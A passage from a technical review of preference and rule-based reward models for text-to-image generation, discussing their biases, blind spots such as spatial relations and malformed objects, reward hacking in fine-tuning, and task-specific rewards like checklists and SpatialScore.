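|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

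The difference in brightness is large for BrushNet and tiny for FLUX.1 Fill. The comparison also leaves out the untrained versions of both models, so it shows that training with PickScore leads to dimmer pictures than training with HPSv2, but not that PickScore gives dim pictures higher scores because they are dim.

Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 rate 1,000 image pairs from each of the datasets used to train HPSv2 and PickScore. In HPSv2's data, the winning images beat the losers by 1.4 points on brightness, 3.6 on composition and 4.1 on colour. In Pick-a-Pic, PickScore's dataset, the differences were 0.01, 0.2 and −0.2, so its raters seem to have been indifferent to all three qualities. If so, when a prompt asks for a gloomy picture, PickScore would neither reward nor penalise the gloom, whereas HPSv2 would tend to penalise it. The pair test also suggests this.

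The better score also depends on the model. BrushNet already makes vibrant images, and training it with HPSv2 made them too bright, with unnatural colours. FLUX.1 Fill makes plainer images, and training it with HPSv2 worked well.

### Sexual content that nobody asked for

*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that fine-tuning with PickScore produces more sexual or otherwise unsafe images than fine-tuning with HPSv2, even for innocent prompts. It attributes this to the many sexual or unsafe prompts in Pick-a-Pic, which reflect that dataset's users more than the general public. The observation is a remark in an appendix, with no count attached. Kirstain and colleagues had already warned that such content could bias their Pick-a-Pic data.

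Better measurements now exist, though not for fine-tuning. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied ReNO to three fast image generators, with prompts such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone", and ran an automatic classifier for unsafe images before and after. Of the scores they tested, PickScore increased the share of flagged images the most. That share rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones, and the proportion of visible skin also rose.

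The claim is reasonably well supported as a description of which images PickScore rates highly, but weakly supported as a description of what fine-tuning does. Sexual prompts in the data are a plausible but unproven cause, since Abdel Magid and colleagues did not retrain the score without them. For someone who wants product photographs of people holding phones, a success condition should state that the subjects stay dressed, because nothing in the reward guarantees it.

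### Does a majority default excuse the scores?

Developers of these scores can fairly say that they set out to predict which image people will like, and that a score favouring sharp, cheerful pictures may be doing that well. Guo and colleagues accept this, and say that the behaviour they found isn't a technical failure. A default that pleases the majority is also useful. Someone who types "a dog in a park" hasn't specified the light, the focus or the dog's mood, and a pleasant image will satisfy more people than a murky one.

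A default fills in only what the user left open, though, and a user who asks for a blurred photograph has specified the focus. Whether the defence still works in that case depends on whose choices the score predicts. Pick-a-Pic's users judged images for their own prompts, so, as with the train window, a version of PickScore that ranked the sharp image first would probably be mispredicting their choices. The paid raters who supplied most of the data for HPSv2 and HPSv3 judged images for other people's prompts, partly on looks, and might well choose the sharp image. The score would then predict the raters' choices accurately but be useless to the person who wrote the prompt. HPSv3's agreement filter will also have discarded much of the evidence of minority tastes.

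Guo and colleagues asked their judges which image fitted the prompt, not which one they liked, so their results can't show whether HPSv3 correctly predicted the preferences of raters who put looks first. Their claim that nothing has technically failed may therefore be too generous to HPSv3. The distinction matters less to the user, who gets the wrong picture either way.

A model seems able to make conventionally attractive pictures by default and ugly ones on request. In the same tests, Nano Banana's images for ordinary captions scored 12.1 on HPSv3, about the same as Flux Dev's, and its images for the rewritten prompts scored 2.7. Requests for ugly pictures may be rare. A language model wrote the 300 prompts and stacked up defects on purpose, and real users may never write anything like them. A company with millions of customers could reasonably accept some failures on rare prompts if the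 alternative were duller pictures for everyone else, but Nano Banana's scores suggest that this tradeoff isn't necessary.

The rarity of such requests also doesn't matter in fine-tuning for a narrow task. If a film studio wants a generator that imitates damaged analogue film, every prompt it trains on is one of these rare requests, and the model's success doesn't depend on whether it satisfies the average user.

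## Faults the scores miss and training exploits

A score that ranks a cheerful face above an angry one pushes the generator away from anger even when the prompt asks for it. Other details of a prompt may not affect the score at all, such as whether a dog is to the left or right of a chair. Training on that score won't correct the dog's position, but it will still change the images' colour, sharpness and style, which do affect the score.

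### One picture, two captions

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, tested what preference scores detect by scoring the same image with two captions, one right and one wrong. A score passes if it is higher with the right caption, so random guessing would pass half the time.

Keeping the image fixed stops good looks from deciding the result. Any score can be split into a part $g(x)$ that depends only on the image (its average over all prompts) and a part $h(x,c)$ for how well this image suits this prompt:

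$$r(x,c) = g(x) + h(x,c)$$

When only the caption changes, $g(x)$ cancels out, so the test measures only $h$. The table gives the percentage of pairs each score got right.

| Test | How the two captions differ | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | Same things, arranged differently | 54.6 | 54.2 | 56.8 | 66.9 |
| CV-Relation | Where objects are relative to each other | 51.7 | 48.9 | 51.8 | 79.1 |
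| WhatsUp | Position in the picture or relative to another object | 50.6 | 50.0 | 52.0 | 85.9 |
| CV-Count | Number of objects | 52.8 | 56.2 | 55.6 | 62.7 |
| CountBench | Number of objects, up to ten | 73.8 | 79.9 | 63.4 | 87.2 |
| SugarCrepe, swap | Attributes exchanged between objects | 64.9 | 67.0 | 83.9 | 72.1 |
| SugarCrepe, replace | One object or attribute changed | 80.6 | 81.9 | 88.4 | 78.2 |
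| SugarCrepe, add | Something extra that isn't in the image | 81.6 | 91.9 | 96.1 | 79.9 |

PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward are near chance on the first four tests. They usually detect when a caption names something that isn't in the image, but they barely distinguish left from right. Unmodified CLIP is about as weak on those four tests, so the weakness probably predates the preference training.

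HPSv3 does much better on position, but Su and colleagues argue that preference training damaged it. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model that reads images and text, whether each picture was a good image of the caption. Qwen got 97.0% on WhatsUp and 83.4% on Winoground, well above HPSv3. This isn't a clean before-and-after comparison, because HPSv3's developers say they started from an earlier Qwen model. In a cleaner test, Su and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-2B, on ImageReward's human choices. Its accuracy at predicting those choices rose from 55.3% to 66.3%, but its average on the caption tests fell from 85.4% to 78.4%, and its WhatsUp score fell by 18 points.

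In training, the prompt stays the same and the image changes. The difference in reward between two images is then

$$r(x_1,c) - r(x_2,c) = \big[g(x_1) - g(x_2)\big] + \big[h(x_1,c) - h(x_2,c)\big]$$

and the image-only part no longer cancels. If $h$ is the same whichever side the dog is on, general appeal decides which of two otherwise matching images gets the higher reward. GRPO's rescaling then turns that difference into a push of the usual strength.

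The caption tests are only indirect evidence about this kind of comparison, but they fit Savani and colleagues' finding that training on PickScore barely improved the position of objects. The training improved counting considerably, despite PickScore's result on CV-Count. PickScore's 73.8% on CountBench shows that it carries some information about number.

To fix this, Su and colleagues added caption pairs to the score's training data. They converted existing datasets of questions about images into 37,444 pairs, each with one image, a true caption and a false one (for counting, the false number is off by one). They mixed these with 119,765 ordinary pairs from ImageReward's data. The resulting score predicted human choices as well as before, at 66.3%, and averaged 85.3% on the caption tests, though its accuracy on CV-Relation fell from 78.9% to 74.5%.

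The score also got better at comparing images generated from the same prompt, which is the comparison that training uses. On MJ-Bench, where people labeled which image in each pair follows the prompt better, adding the caption pairs raised accuracy by 5.6 points overall and by 8.9 points for counting. So at least part of the weakness comes from the usual data, in which the two images differ in looks as well as accuracy, and a model can predict most choices from looks.

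### When PickScore hardly varies

Newer generators make fewer obvious mistakes, which leaves fewer differences for a score to detect. *CAST* (Yu and Lu, 2026) scored 307,772 images from four strong open generators (Qwen-Image-2512, FLUX.2-dev, HiDream and ZImage) with PickScore and GenEval 2. GenEval 2 is a harder successor to GenEval that splits each prompt into 3 to 10 facts, such as "three cows" or "pink", and checks each one.

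| Measure | Mean score, by generator | Spread relative to mean | 
|---|---|---|
| PickScore (rescaled) | 0.887 to 0.907 | 0.045 to 0.048 |
| GenEval 2 | 0.734 to 0.829 | 0.177 to 0.225 |

Yu and Lu conclude that PickScore has reached its ceiling on these generators and gives training almost nothing to work with.

But GRPO rescales each group's rewards, so a narrow spread doesn't by itself weaken training. (The formula Yu and Lu use adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation it divides by, which matters only when the spread is nearly zero.) Their measure of spread also depends on where the scale starts. Subtracting 0.8 from every PickScore would change no advantage but would raise the relative spread from about 0.046 to about 0.4, above GenEval 2's. The figures also pool images from many prompts, while GRPO compares only images for the same prompt.

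However, normalising can't restore lost information. Suppose the real differences in quality within a group have a standard deviation of 4, and the score's random error has a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between advantage and real quality is then $4/\sqrt{4^2+1^2}$, or 0.97. If a better generator shrinks the real differences to 0.5 while the error stays at 1, the correlation falls to $0.5/\sqrt{0.5^2+1^2}$, or 0.45. The advantages are as large as before, but most of their variation now comes from error. A narrow spread is therefore a problem if the real differences have shrunk more than the error, and you can't tell from the spread alone whether that has happened.

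Yu and Lu also checked whether PickScore and GenEval 2 ranked pairs of images made for the same prompt in the same order. The two scores agreed on 52.5% to 56.7% of pairs, depending on the generator, where chance would give 50%. If both scores follow bell curves, that corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.21. GenEval 2 relies on a model's answers about each image, and mistakes in those answers would also pull agreement towards 50%. Even so, on these generators PickScore seems to depend very little on whether an image gets the facts right.

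Yu and Lu describe one training run as using a preference reward, but the reward was an aesthetic predictor that scores the image without considering the prompt. In short runs of 128 updates with this reward, FLUX.2-dev's GenEval 2 score fell from 83.2 to 81.9, and Qwen-Image-2512's hardly changed (78.0 to 77.9). Accuracy stayed flat or slipped a little when only $g(x)$ guided the training. Yu and Lu didn't test the effect of training a generator on PickScore.

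Training on the average GenEval 2 score raised the two results to 84.5 and 79.6. Yu and Lu's method, CAST, raised them further, to 86.0 and 80.8. An average doesn't show which fact failed, so a picture with a missing clock can get the same reward as one with all the clocks in the wrong place. CAST computes a separate advantage for each fact and applies it mainly to the part of the image the evaluating model attended to when checking that fact. Scores on a separate test of overall quality also improved slightly. But the same frozen model supplied the reward and graded the GenEval 2 results, so some of the gain may come from exploiting that model's errors.

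### Training on looks or on detections

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of rewards. The model trained was Janus-Pro, which builds an image by choosing visual tokens one at a time from a fixed vocabulary, much as a language model writes text. Reinforcement learning works here too, because the probability of each token is known, but the details may not carry over to diffusion models, which start from noise.

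Hong and colleagues fine-tuned four copies of a text-to-image model with different rewards. The first used HPSv2 (which they call HPS). The second used Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for the objects a text names, and the third used ORM, a model tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. The fourth used HPSv2 and the detector together. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps, and they tracked eight automatic measures throughout.

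Each reward mostly improved the measures that resemble it. Training on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 and predicted aesthetic scores but lowered the detector and ORM scores. Shortly after step 1,200, the measures began to collapse. Training on the detector or ORM raised both of those scores but lowered HPSv2, aesthetics and image quality. PickScore did not rise consistently under any of the rewards, including HPSv2, so the HPSv2 run's gains did not carry over to every preference score.

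After fine-tuning, the HPSv2 model made vivid, oversaturated pictures with striking backgrounds, while the detector and ORM models made plain scenes with the object in the middle.

The pattern is less tidy on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some knowledge, such as "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival", which should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o graded the images. For the larger Janus-Pro, with 7 billion parameters, the results were:

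| Reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPSv2 + ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| Detector | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Detector + ArtifactReward | 0.447 | 0.630 | 0.547 |
| HPSv2 + detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPSv2 + detector + ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

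Hong and colleagues built a reward called ArtifactReward to catch malformed objects. Training on HPSv2 alone made the larger model's pictures prettier, less realistic and slightly less consistent with the prompt. The smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, improved on all three measures after the same training, with consistency rising from 0.242 to 0.296. It started from a much lower level, so it may still have had obvious faults that HPSv2 could detect. Training on a preference score therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy, even within the same family of generators.

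### Malformed rackets

Some faults appeared whichever reward Hong and colleagues used. Tennis rackets bent in impossible ways, people had extra limbs, and in one image a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether the rewards detect such faults, they collected 202 pairs of images, each with a clean and a malformed image for the same prompt. A reward got one point for each pair in which it scored the clean image higher and half a point for each tie.

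| Score | Clean image higher | Tie | Malformed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| Detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

With 202 pairs, random guessing would have a standard error of about 0.035, so HPSv2's result is indistinguishable from chance. The aesthetic predictor's result is more than two standard errors below chance, which suggests it slightly favours malformed images. The published comparison doesn't include PickScore.

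HPSv2 and the detector have similar accuracy but would affect training differently. The detector gives both images in most pairs the same score, so it would favor neither in training. HPSv2 always scores one image higher. For "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", it gave 0.290 to a malformed image and 0.227 to a clean one, so training on such a pair with HPSv2 as the reward would make the malformed image more likely.

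ArtifactReward needed little data. Hong and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a plain question about whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts. They then used about 200 labelled images to improve the wording. In each round, a language model looked at examples the current wording got wrong and proposed new versions, and the best ones survived. The reward is the probability that the model answers "no" instead of "yes":

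$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

Hong and colleagues don't report a separate test set, so the 0.80 may be somewhat too high if the tuning used some of the same images.

The training results are better evidence, because GPT-4o graded them. Adding ArtifactReward to HPSv2 raised the larger model's realism from 0.475 to 0.661, well above the base model's 0.547. Adding it to each of the other rewards tested also raised realism, at both model sizes. Aesthetics fell in the HPSv2 run, from 0.653 to 0.582, probably because the colours became less exaggerated. The tuned question includes an instruction to disregard deliberate artistic styles. This matters for someone who wants an image to look like damaged film, but nobody has tested whether the model can distinguish a deliberate style from a fault.

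### How training can spread a fault that earns nothing

It isn't obvious why optimisation would produce malformed rackets if they don't affect the score. Hong and colleagues describe this as the generator exploiting a loophole, but they don't count malformed images before and after training. Their main evidence is that ArtifactReward's score didn't rise meaningfully in any run trained without it. That shows the training failed to remove the faults, as we would expect if they didn't affect the reward. The larger model's loss of realism with HPSv2 suggests that something also got worse.

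Training can make a fault more common overall, even if the reward ignores it, when the fault tends to occur alongside something the reward favours. The ideal result of KL-penalised training multiplies the base model's probability of each image by $e^{kr}$, where $r$ is the image's reward and $k$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. Two images with the same reward keep the same relative probability, so the fault stays exactly as common among images that are otherwise alike.

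Suppose 30% of the base model's pictures are vivid and the rest plain, and that the racket is malformed in 20% of the vivid pictures and 5% of the plain ones. Overall, 9.5% of the rackets are malformed. Fine-tuning with a reward that is higher for vivid colour but unaffected by the racket then raises the vivid share to 90%. The malformed share nearly doubles, to $0.9 \times 20\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 18.5\%$, although the reward never scored a malformed racket above a sound one in an otherwise identical picture.

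Real training can also change image properties that have no consistent effect on the reward. *NORMGUARD* (Pan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore. The rescaled score rose from 0.768 to between 0.849 and 0.869, depending on the training method, while the images became too sharp and too high in contrast, with an unnatural white balance.

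They traced part of this to the flow model's velocity, the direction and distance it moves at each step on the way from noise to image. Training had lengthened these steps by 5% to 15%. If $\epsilon$ is the starting noise, $x_0$ the finished image and $D = \epsilon - x_0$ the total movement, then lengthening every step by a fraction $\delta$ gives

$$x_0' = \epsilon - (1+\delta)D = (1+\delta)x_0 - \delta\epsilon$$

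The noise and the image are almost uncorrelated, so lengthening the steps by a fraction $\delta$ increases the average squared size of the result by about $2\delta$. Steps that are 10% longer increase it by about 20%, which appears as stronger contrast and harder edges. Pan and colleagues measured a 24% to 46% increase in the variation of brightness, somewhat more than this simple calculation predicts.

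PickScore doesn't seem to have rewarded longer steps. Over 6,400 samples, slightly lengthening the steps raised the score for some images and lowered it for others, with an average effect close to zero. The calculation covers only very small changes, so it doesn't rule out a reward for larger ones. Still, the oversharpening looks more like drift that the score didn't prevent than something it rewarded.

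Shortening the steps again after training didn't repair the pictures, presumably because the rest of the network had adapted to the longer ones. Pan and colleagues instead added a penalty during training, with $v_\theta$ the current velocity and $v_{\text{ref}}$ the base model's:

$$\lambda \cdot \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\lVert v_\theta\rVert^2 - \lVert v_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}{\lVert v_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}\right\}$$

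The penalty is $0.21\lambda$ for a step that is 10% too long and zero for a step of the right length or shorter. Two vision-language models rated images from training with the penalty better than images from training without it, and most of the gain in PickScore remained.

### Does the KL penalty prevent hacking or delay it?

The ordinary KL penalty discourages every kind of departure from the base model. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, conclude that it mainly delays reward hacking. They trained generators on preference scores and on rule-based rewards, and found that the penalty slowed the rise in reward. But when runs with and without it reached similar rewards, the images showed similar faults. With preference scores, the images converged on the same few styles and colours, and with rule-based rewards they lost their backgrounds.

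Liu and colleagues found that, at the same accuracy on GenEval, image quality was much better with the penalty than without it. This suggests that the penalty does more than delay the damage, since otherwise quality should have been about equal.

The starting point may be part of the explanation. Liang and colleagues trained without classifier-free guidance, and their Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium started at 0.20 on GenEval, compared with 0.63 in Liu and colleagues' work. It had much more room to improve, and staying close to a model that makes poor images offers less protection. Liang and colleagues also judged quality by how the images looked, while Liu and colleagues used an automatic score.

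The two results are also compatible if they involve different kinds of fault. Among models that earn the same reward, the ideal KL-penalised model is the one closest to the base model, so it avoids changes that bring no reward. This could explain much of the quality that Liu and colleagues preserved. But if objects are easier to detect against an empty background, removing background detail raises the reward, and the penalty only sets how much reward the model must gain to justify the change.

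A strong penalty also holds back useful changes. In *GARDO*, He and colleagues therefore apply it only to images whose reward looks suspicious. They rank each image in a batch by the reward used for training, $\tilde R$, and by $K$ other scores, $\hat R_1$ to $\hat R_K$, and compute

$$U(x) = w\big(\tilde R(x)\big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{n=1}^{K} w\big(\hat R_n(x)\big)$$

where $w$ is the share of the batch that the image beats. For instance, an image might beat 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 30% on predicted aesthetics and 40% on ImageReward, the two other scores they use. Then $U$ is $0.95 - 0.35$, or 0.60, and the image is probably among those that get the penalty. He and colleagues report that penalising only the most suspicious 10% or so is enough to prevent hacking. They also replace the reference model with a recent copy of the generator from time to time, so that the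 penalty doesn't tie it permanently to the original.

The method suits the reward hacking in their example, where a generator rewarded only for legible text drew the words on noisy images with blurred backgrounds. An aesthetic predictor can detect that something is wrong with such images. The method would help less with malformed rackets, because ImageReward scored the clean image higher in only about two thirds of Hong and colleagues' pairs, and a similar aesthetic predictor did worse than chance.

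This selection could work against the goal for a task that calls for an unpopular look. If a film studio trained on a reward for convincing damaged film, its best images would rank high on that reward and low on aesthetics. The method flags images with that combination, so the penalty would fall mostly on successful images.

### Adding a second reward

Rewards written for one kind of success can also be hacked. Liang and colleagues found that training on GenEval alone often produced the right objects with nothing behind them. GenEval's rules ignore the background, so leaving it empty doesn't lower the score. Adding HPSv2.1 kept the objects and made the scenes richer and more natural. Hacking started later and was milder, but it still appeared after long enough training, so Liang and colleagues also recommend stopping early.

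Hong and colleagues' results also favour combining rewards. The larger Janus-Pro model scored higher on all three WISE measures when trained with HPSv2 and the detector together than with either alone. Training with the detector alone lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.517, and adding HPSv2 raised it to 0.570. So a general preference score that is a poor sole reward can still restore image quality lost in training on a narrow reward.

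The price depends on the training method. Liang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with equal weights on GenEval, HPSv2.1 and CLIP, and compared the results with training on GenEval alone:

| Training method | GenEval, sole reward | GenEval, mixed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.962 | 0.771 |
| Liang and colleagues' method | 0.976 | 0.924 |

The method trains an extra network to predict the final reward from a half-finished image, with a separate output for each reward. In a test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using a single output for all the rewards gave worse results on every reward. The mixed runs also drew only a third of their prompts from GenEval's set, so some of the drop may come from less training on that task.

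Mixing rewards helps with a fault only if the fault lowers at least one of them. Malformed objects barely lower either the HPSv2 score or the detector's, so they barely lower the sum. Hong and colleagues still found such objects when they trained on both. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism from 0.570 to 0.647 because it supplied information the other two lacked.

### When the reward opposes the goal

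These penalties limit the side effects of chasing a reward, so they can only help if the reward points roughly the right way. Suppose a base model succeeds 40% of the time at drawing a view from a train window, and that every success scores half a point lower than every failure. For ideal training with a KL penalty, the success rate would be:

| Strength of training ($k$) | Success rate |
|---|---|
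| 1 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 39% |
| 0 (no training) | 40% |

A stronger penalty brings the model's success rate back towards 40% but never above it. Limiting the length of the velocity would keep the landscape's contrast natural, but the window would still be missing. ArtifactReward would at best improve the shape of the landscape's trees. The success rate can rise above 40% only if the reward changes so that images with the window score higher than images without it.

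## Rewards built for one task, and what the data cost

The most direct way to give images with the window a higher reward is to check for the window. A developer can do this with a program, with written questions that a vision-language model answers, or with a new score trained on examples of the task. A program needs no new labels and written questions need few, but a trained score can need tens of thousands of labels.

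### Checks that a program can run

GenEval uses an object detector to find the objects in an image and a classifier to name their colours, then compares the objects' number, colours and positions with the request. For the blue rose, the detector would have to find exactly one rose and a vase, the classifier would have to label the rose blue, and the rose would have to be in the right place relative to the vase. Fine-tuning with these checks as the reward brought Liu and colleagues' generator close to a perfect score on GenEval itself.

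But the detector's mistakes become mistakes in the reward. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*, show that GenEval's check often goes wrong when one object partly hides another. They also tested a version of the open generator FLUX.1-dev trained on GenEval's rules. This version left out objects named in longer prompts, such as candles and a tent, and drew jackets floating in mid-air. Its overall score on DPG-Bench, a test with long prompts, fell from 82.9 to 57.0.

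The training prompts may also have contributed to that fall. GenEval's position prompts all follow one short template, so the generator was not fine-tuned on long ones. The fall might not matter to someone who only needs a single short prompt to work.

Programs can also check text. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, found that reward training could badly damage text rendering in the generator Ideogram-4, so they added a reward for it. A vision-language model transcribes all the text in the image without seeing the prompt. A program then scores each phrase the prompt asked for:

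$$0.5\cdot\text{exact} + 0.3\cdot\text{partial} + 0.2\cdot\text{recall}$$

"Exact" is 1 if the phrase appears letter for letter and 0 otherwise, "partial" measures how similar the spelling is, and "recall" is the share of the phrase's words that appear. Suppose a sign should read "OPEN LATE" and the image has "OPEN LAT". If the partial score is 0.9, the reward is 0 + 0.27 + 0.10, or 0.37. Partial credit matters on hard phrases because it can still rank the images in a group when all of them misspell the phrase.

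### A checklist and a model to answer it

A detector can't check most requirements, but they are easy to phrase as yes-or-no questions. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban and colleagues used the language model Gemini-3-Pro to break each prompt into such questions once, before training. During training, an open vision-language model, Qwen3.5-27B, answers them for every generated image. The reward is the share of questions the model answers "yes".

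Some questions depend on others. If there is no vase, the judge doesn't get the question of whether the rose is inside it, and the answer counts as "no". A checklist for the blue rose might work like this:

| Question | Depends on | Two blue roses in a vase | One blue rose on a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a rose? | – | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Is it blue? | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Is there exactly one? | 1 | No | Yes |
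| 4. Is there a vase? | – | Yes | No |
| 5. Is the rose inside the vase? | 1 and 4 | Yes | No (not asked) |
| Reward | | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If the questions cover the whole success condition and the answers are right, only a successful image can score 1.0, so there is no reward-target mismatch. The developer can also write questions about things the prompt leaves out, such as whether the viewer's own train is visible.

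The judge's answers aren't always right. Ban and colleagues had a person answer 1,810 questions about 100 images, and Qwen3.5-27B, the chosen judge, agreed on 91.9%. A judge that always answered "yes" would have been right about 70% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B also missed between 15% and 19% of the requirements that images failed, and those failures matter most for a reward.

If each answer has a 91.9% chance of being right and errors are independent, all five answers about the rose would be right 66% of the time. For a list of 18 questions, the average length in the training set, all the answers would be right only 22% of the time. This is a good reason to reward the share of "yes" answers instead of requiring every answer to be "yes", because one wrong answer out of 18 then changes the reward by only about 0.06.

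### What the checklist adds to PickScore

Ban and colleagues used these rewards to train two generators on 10,000 prompts from Arena, a website where users compare images from different generators and vote. They then tested the models on 310 harder prompts with about 30 questions each. The table gives the average share of "yes" answers:

| Reward | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
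| None (base model) | 0.328 | 0.446 |
| PickScore | 0.353 | 0.463 |
| HPSv3 | 0.281 | 0.468 |
| Four general scores together | 0.322 | 0.461 |
| PickScore + checklist | 0.405 | 0.529 |

PickScore alone helped a little. Adding the checklist helped much more, but combining PickScore with three other general scores did not. A model other than Qwen answered the test questions, so the gain doesn't come only from exploiting Qwen's mistakes. However, Gemini-3-Pro wrote the questions for both training and testing.

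People also modestly preferred the combined model's images, choosing them over the base model's in 55.9% of 760 comparisons and over the PickScore-trained model's in 56.2% of 274.

When two rewards are simply added, the one that varies more within a group of images has more influence on the sum. If PickScore varies by 0.5 and the checklist by 0.1, PickScore has five times as much influence. Ban and colleagues therefore rescale each reward separately within the group before adding them, a technique called GDPO.

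The evidence for this step is weak. An AI judge preferred the GDPO model to the plain-sum model in 51.3% of comparisons on 1,000 prompts, a difference that could be due to chance. On faithfulness to the prompt alone, the plain-sum model won 57.2% to 42.8%. Those verdicts come from a keyword search of the judge's written reasoning, which left 30% to 40% of them unclassified. For a narrow task, the plain sum may well be the better choice.

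Three changes to the checklist made the overall results worse:

- Ignoring the dependencies between questions gave a model that won only 45.8% of comparisons with the full version.
- Replacing each prompt's own questions with 15 general ones, such as whether the key objects are present, cost 3.4 points.
- Replacing PickScore with a second checklist about looks cost 1.7 points, about the size of the sampling error, and took roughly ten times as much computing.

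However, the model trained with two checklists and no PickScore beat the PickScore version on faithfulness, 60.3% to 39.7%. PickScore made the pictures more appealing but somewhat less accurate, much as it did when Fang and colleagues added it to GenEval's rules.

### Training a score on swapped positions

A checklist doesn't help if the model applying it misinterprets the images. Tang and colleagues found that open vision-language models often made such mistakes when prompts described the positions of several objects. The best proprietary models were accurate, but they considered these too expensive to query for every image in training, so they trained their own scoring model, SpatialScore.

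GPT-5 wrote prompts that described several spatial relations, such as a frying pan on the left burner of a stovetop and a kettle on the right. It then changed one or more of those relations, for example by swapping the pan and the kettle, and kept the rest. The same image generator made an image from each prompt. The image from the original prompt was labeled as preferred and the image from the altered prompt as rejected.

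Human reviewers checked every pair and discarded those in which the preferred image didn't match the original description or both images had the same layout. About 80,000 pairs remained.

Using the same generator for both images keeps their quality similar, so a model can't predict the right answer by picking the better-looking one. The way each pair is built also determines its label, so people only have to confirm it.

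SpatialScore starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and learns from the pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss as general preference scores. Tang and colleagues tested it on 365 new pairs:

| Score or judge | Correct |
|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 46.3% |
| ImageReward | 47.9% |
| PickScore | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training | 60.2% |
| HPSv3 | 65.2% |
| GPT-5 | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1% |
| SpatialScore | 95.77% |

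PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2.1 score within the range expected from random guessing. SpatialScore beats Gemini by only two or three pairs, so the two are effectively tied. The test also favored SpatialScore, because its pairs were made with the same method and the same three generators as SpatialScore's training pairs. Still, SpatialScore scored over 35 points higher than the model it was trained from, and it is small enough to use in training.

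When Tang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with SpatialScore as the reward, its average SpatialScore rose from 2.18 to 7.81. That alone proves little, since training normally raises its own reward. Other tests, with other judges, are more informative:

| Test | Base model | GenEval's rules as reward | SpatialScore as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPG-Bench, spatial relations | 0.871 | 0.742 | 0.932 |
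| TIIF-Bench, basic relations, short prompts | 0.769 | 0.851 | 0.875 |
| TIIF-Bench, basic relations, long prompts | 0.758 | 0.577 | 0.845 |
| UniGenBench++, 2D layout, long prompts | 0.819 | 0.445 | 0.891 |
| UniGenBench++, 3D layout, long prompts | 0.742 | 0.405 | 0.801 |

Training with SpatialScore improved all of these measures. It also improved a stronger generator, Qwen-Image, but by less because there was less to correct. Qwen-Image's 3D layout score on UniGenBench++'s long prompts rose from 0.860 to 0.893.

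FLUX.1-dev's overall GenEval score rose from 0.65 to 0.78. Counting rose from 0.70 to 0.88 even though SpatialScore's training pairs targeted position, which rose from 0.19 to only 0.37. Liu and colleagues reached 0.99 on position by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium directly on GenEval's rules. When a program can check exactly what a developer wants, it is hard to beat as a reward. SpatialScore is more useful for scenes that the program can't handle.

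### Separate labels for accuracy and looks

SpatialScore measures one ability, whereas *HPSv3++* still aims for a general score but asks annotators separately which image in a pair follows the text better and which looks better. Qwen-Image generated six images for each of about 185,000 prompts. Annotators compared pairs of these images, giving about 145,000 judgments on text-following and 164,000 on looks.

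Two models, HPSv3 and Qwen3-VL-32B, then checked the verdicts. A verdict was dropped only if both models disagreed with it. This removed nearly a third of the verdicts and left about 212,000 pairs, 95,000 for text-following and 117,000 for aesthetics. Some of the dropped verdicts will have been mistakes, but others may have been correct and gone against a bias the two models share.

HPSv3++ is trained on both sets of labels but produces a single score, so a developer can't use it to reward accuracy and ignore looks. If one image in a pair fits the prompt better and the other looks better, the two labels push that score in opposite directions. A developer with a narrow task would do better to train a score on the 95,000 text-following pairs alone.

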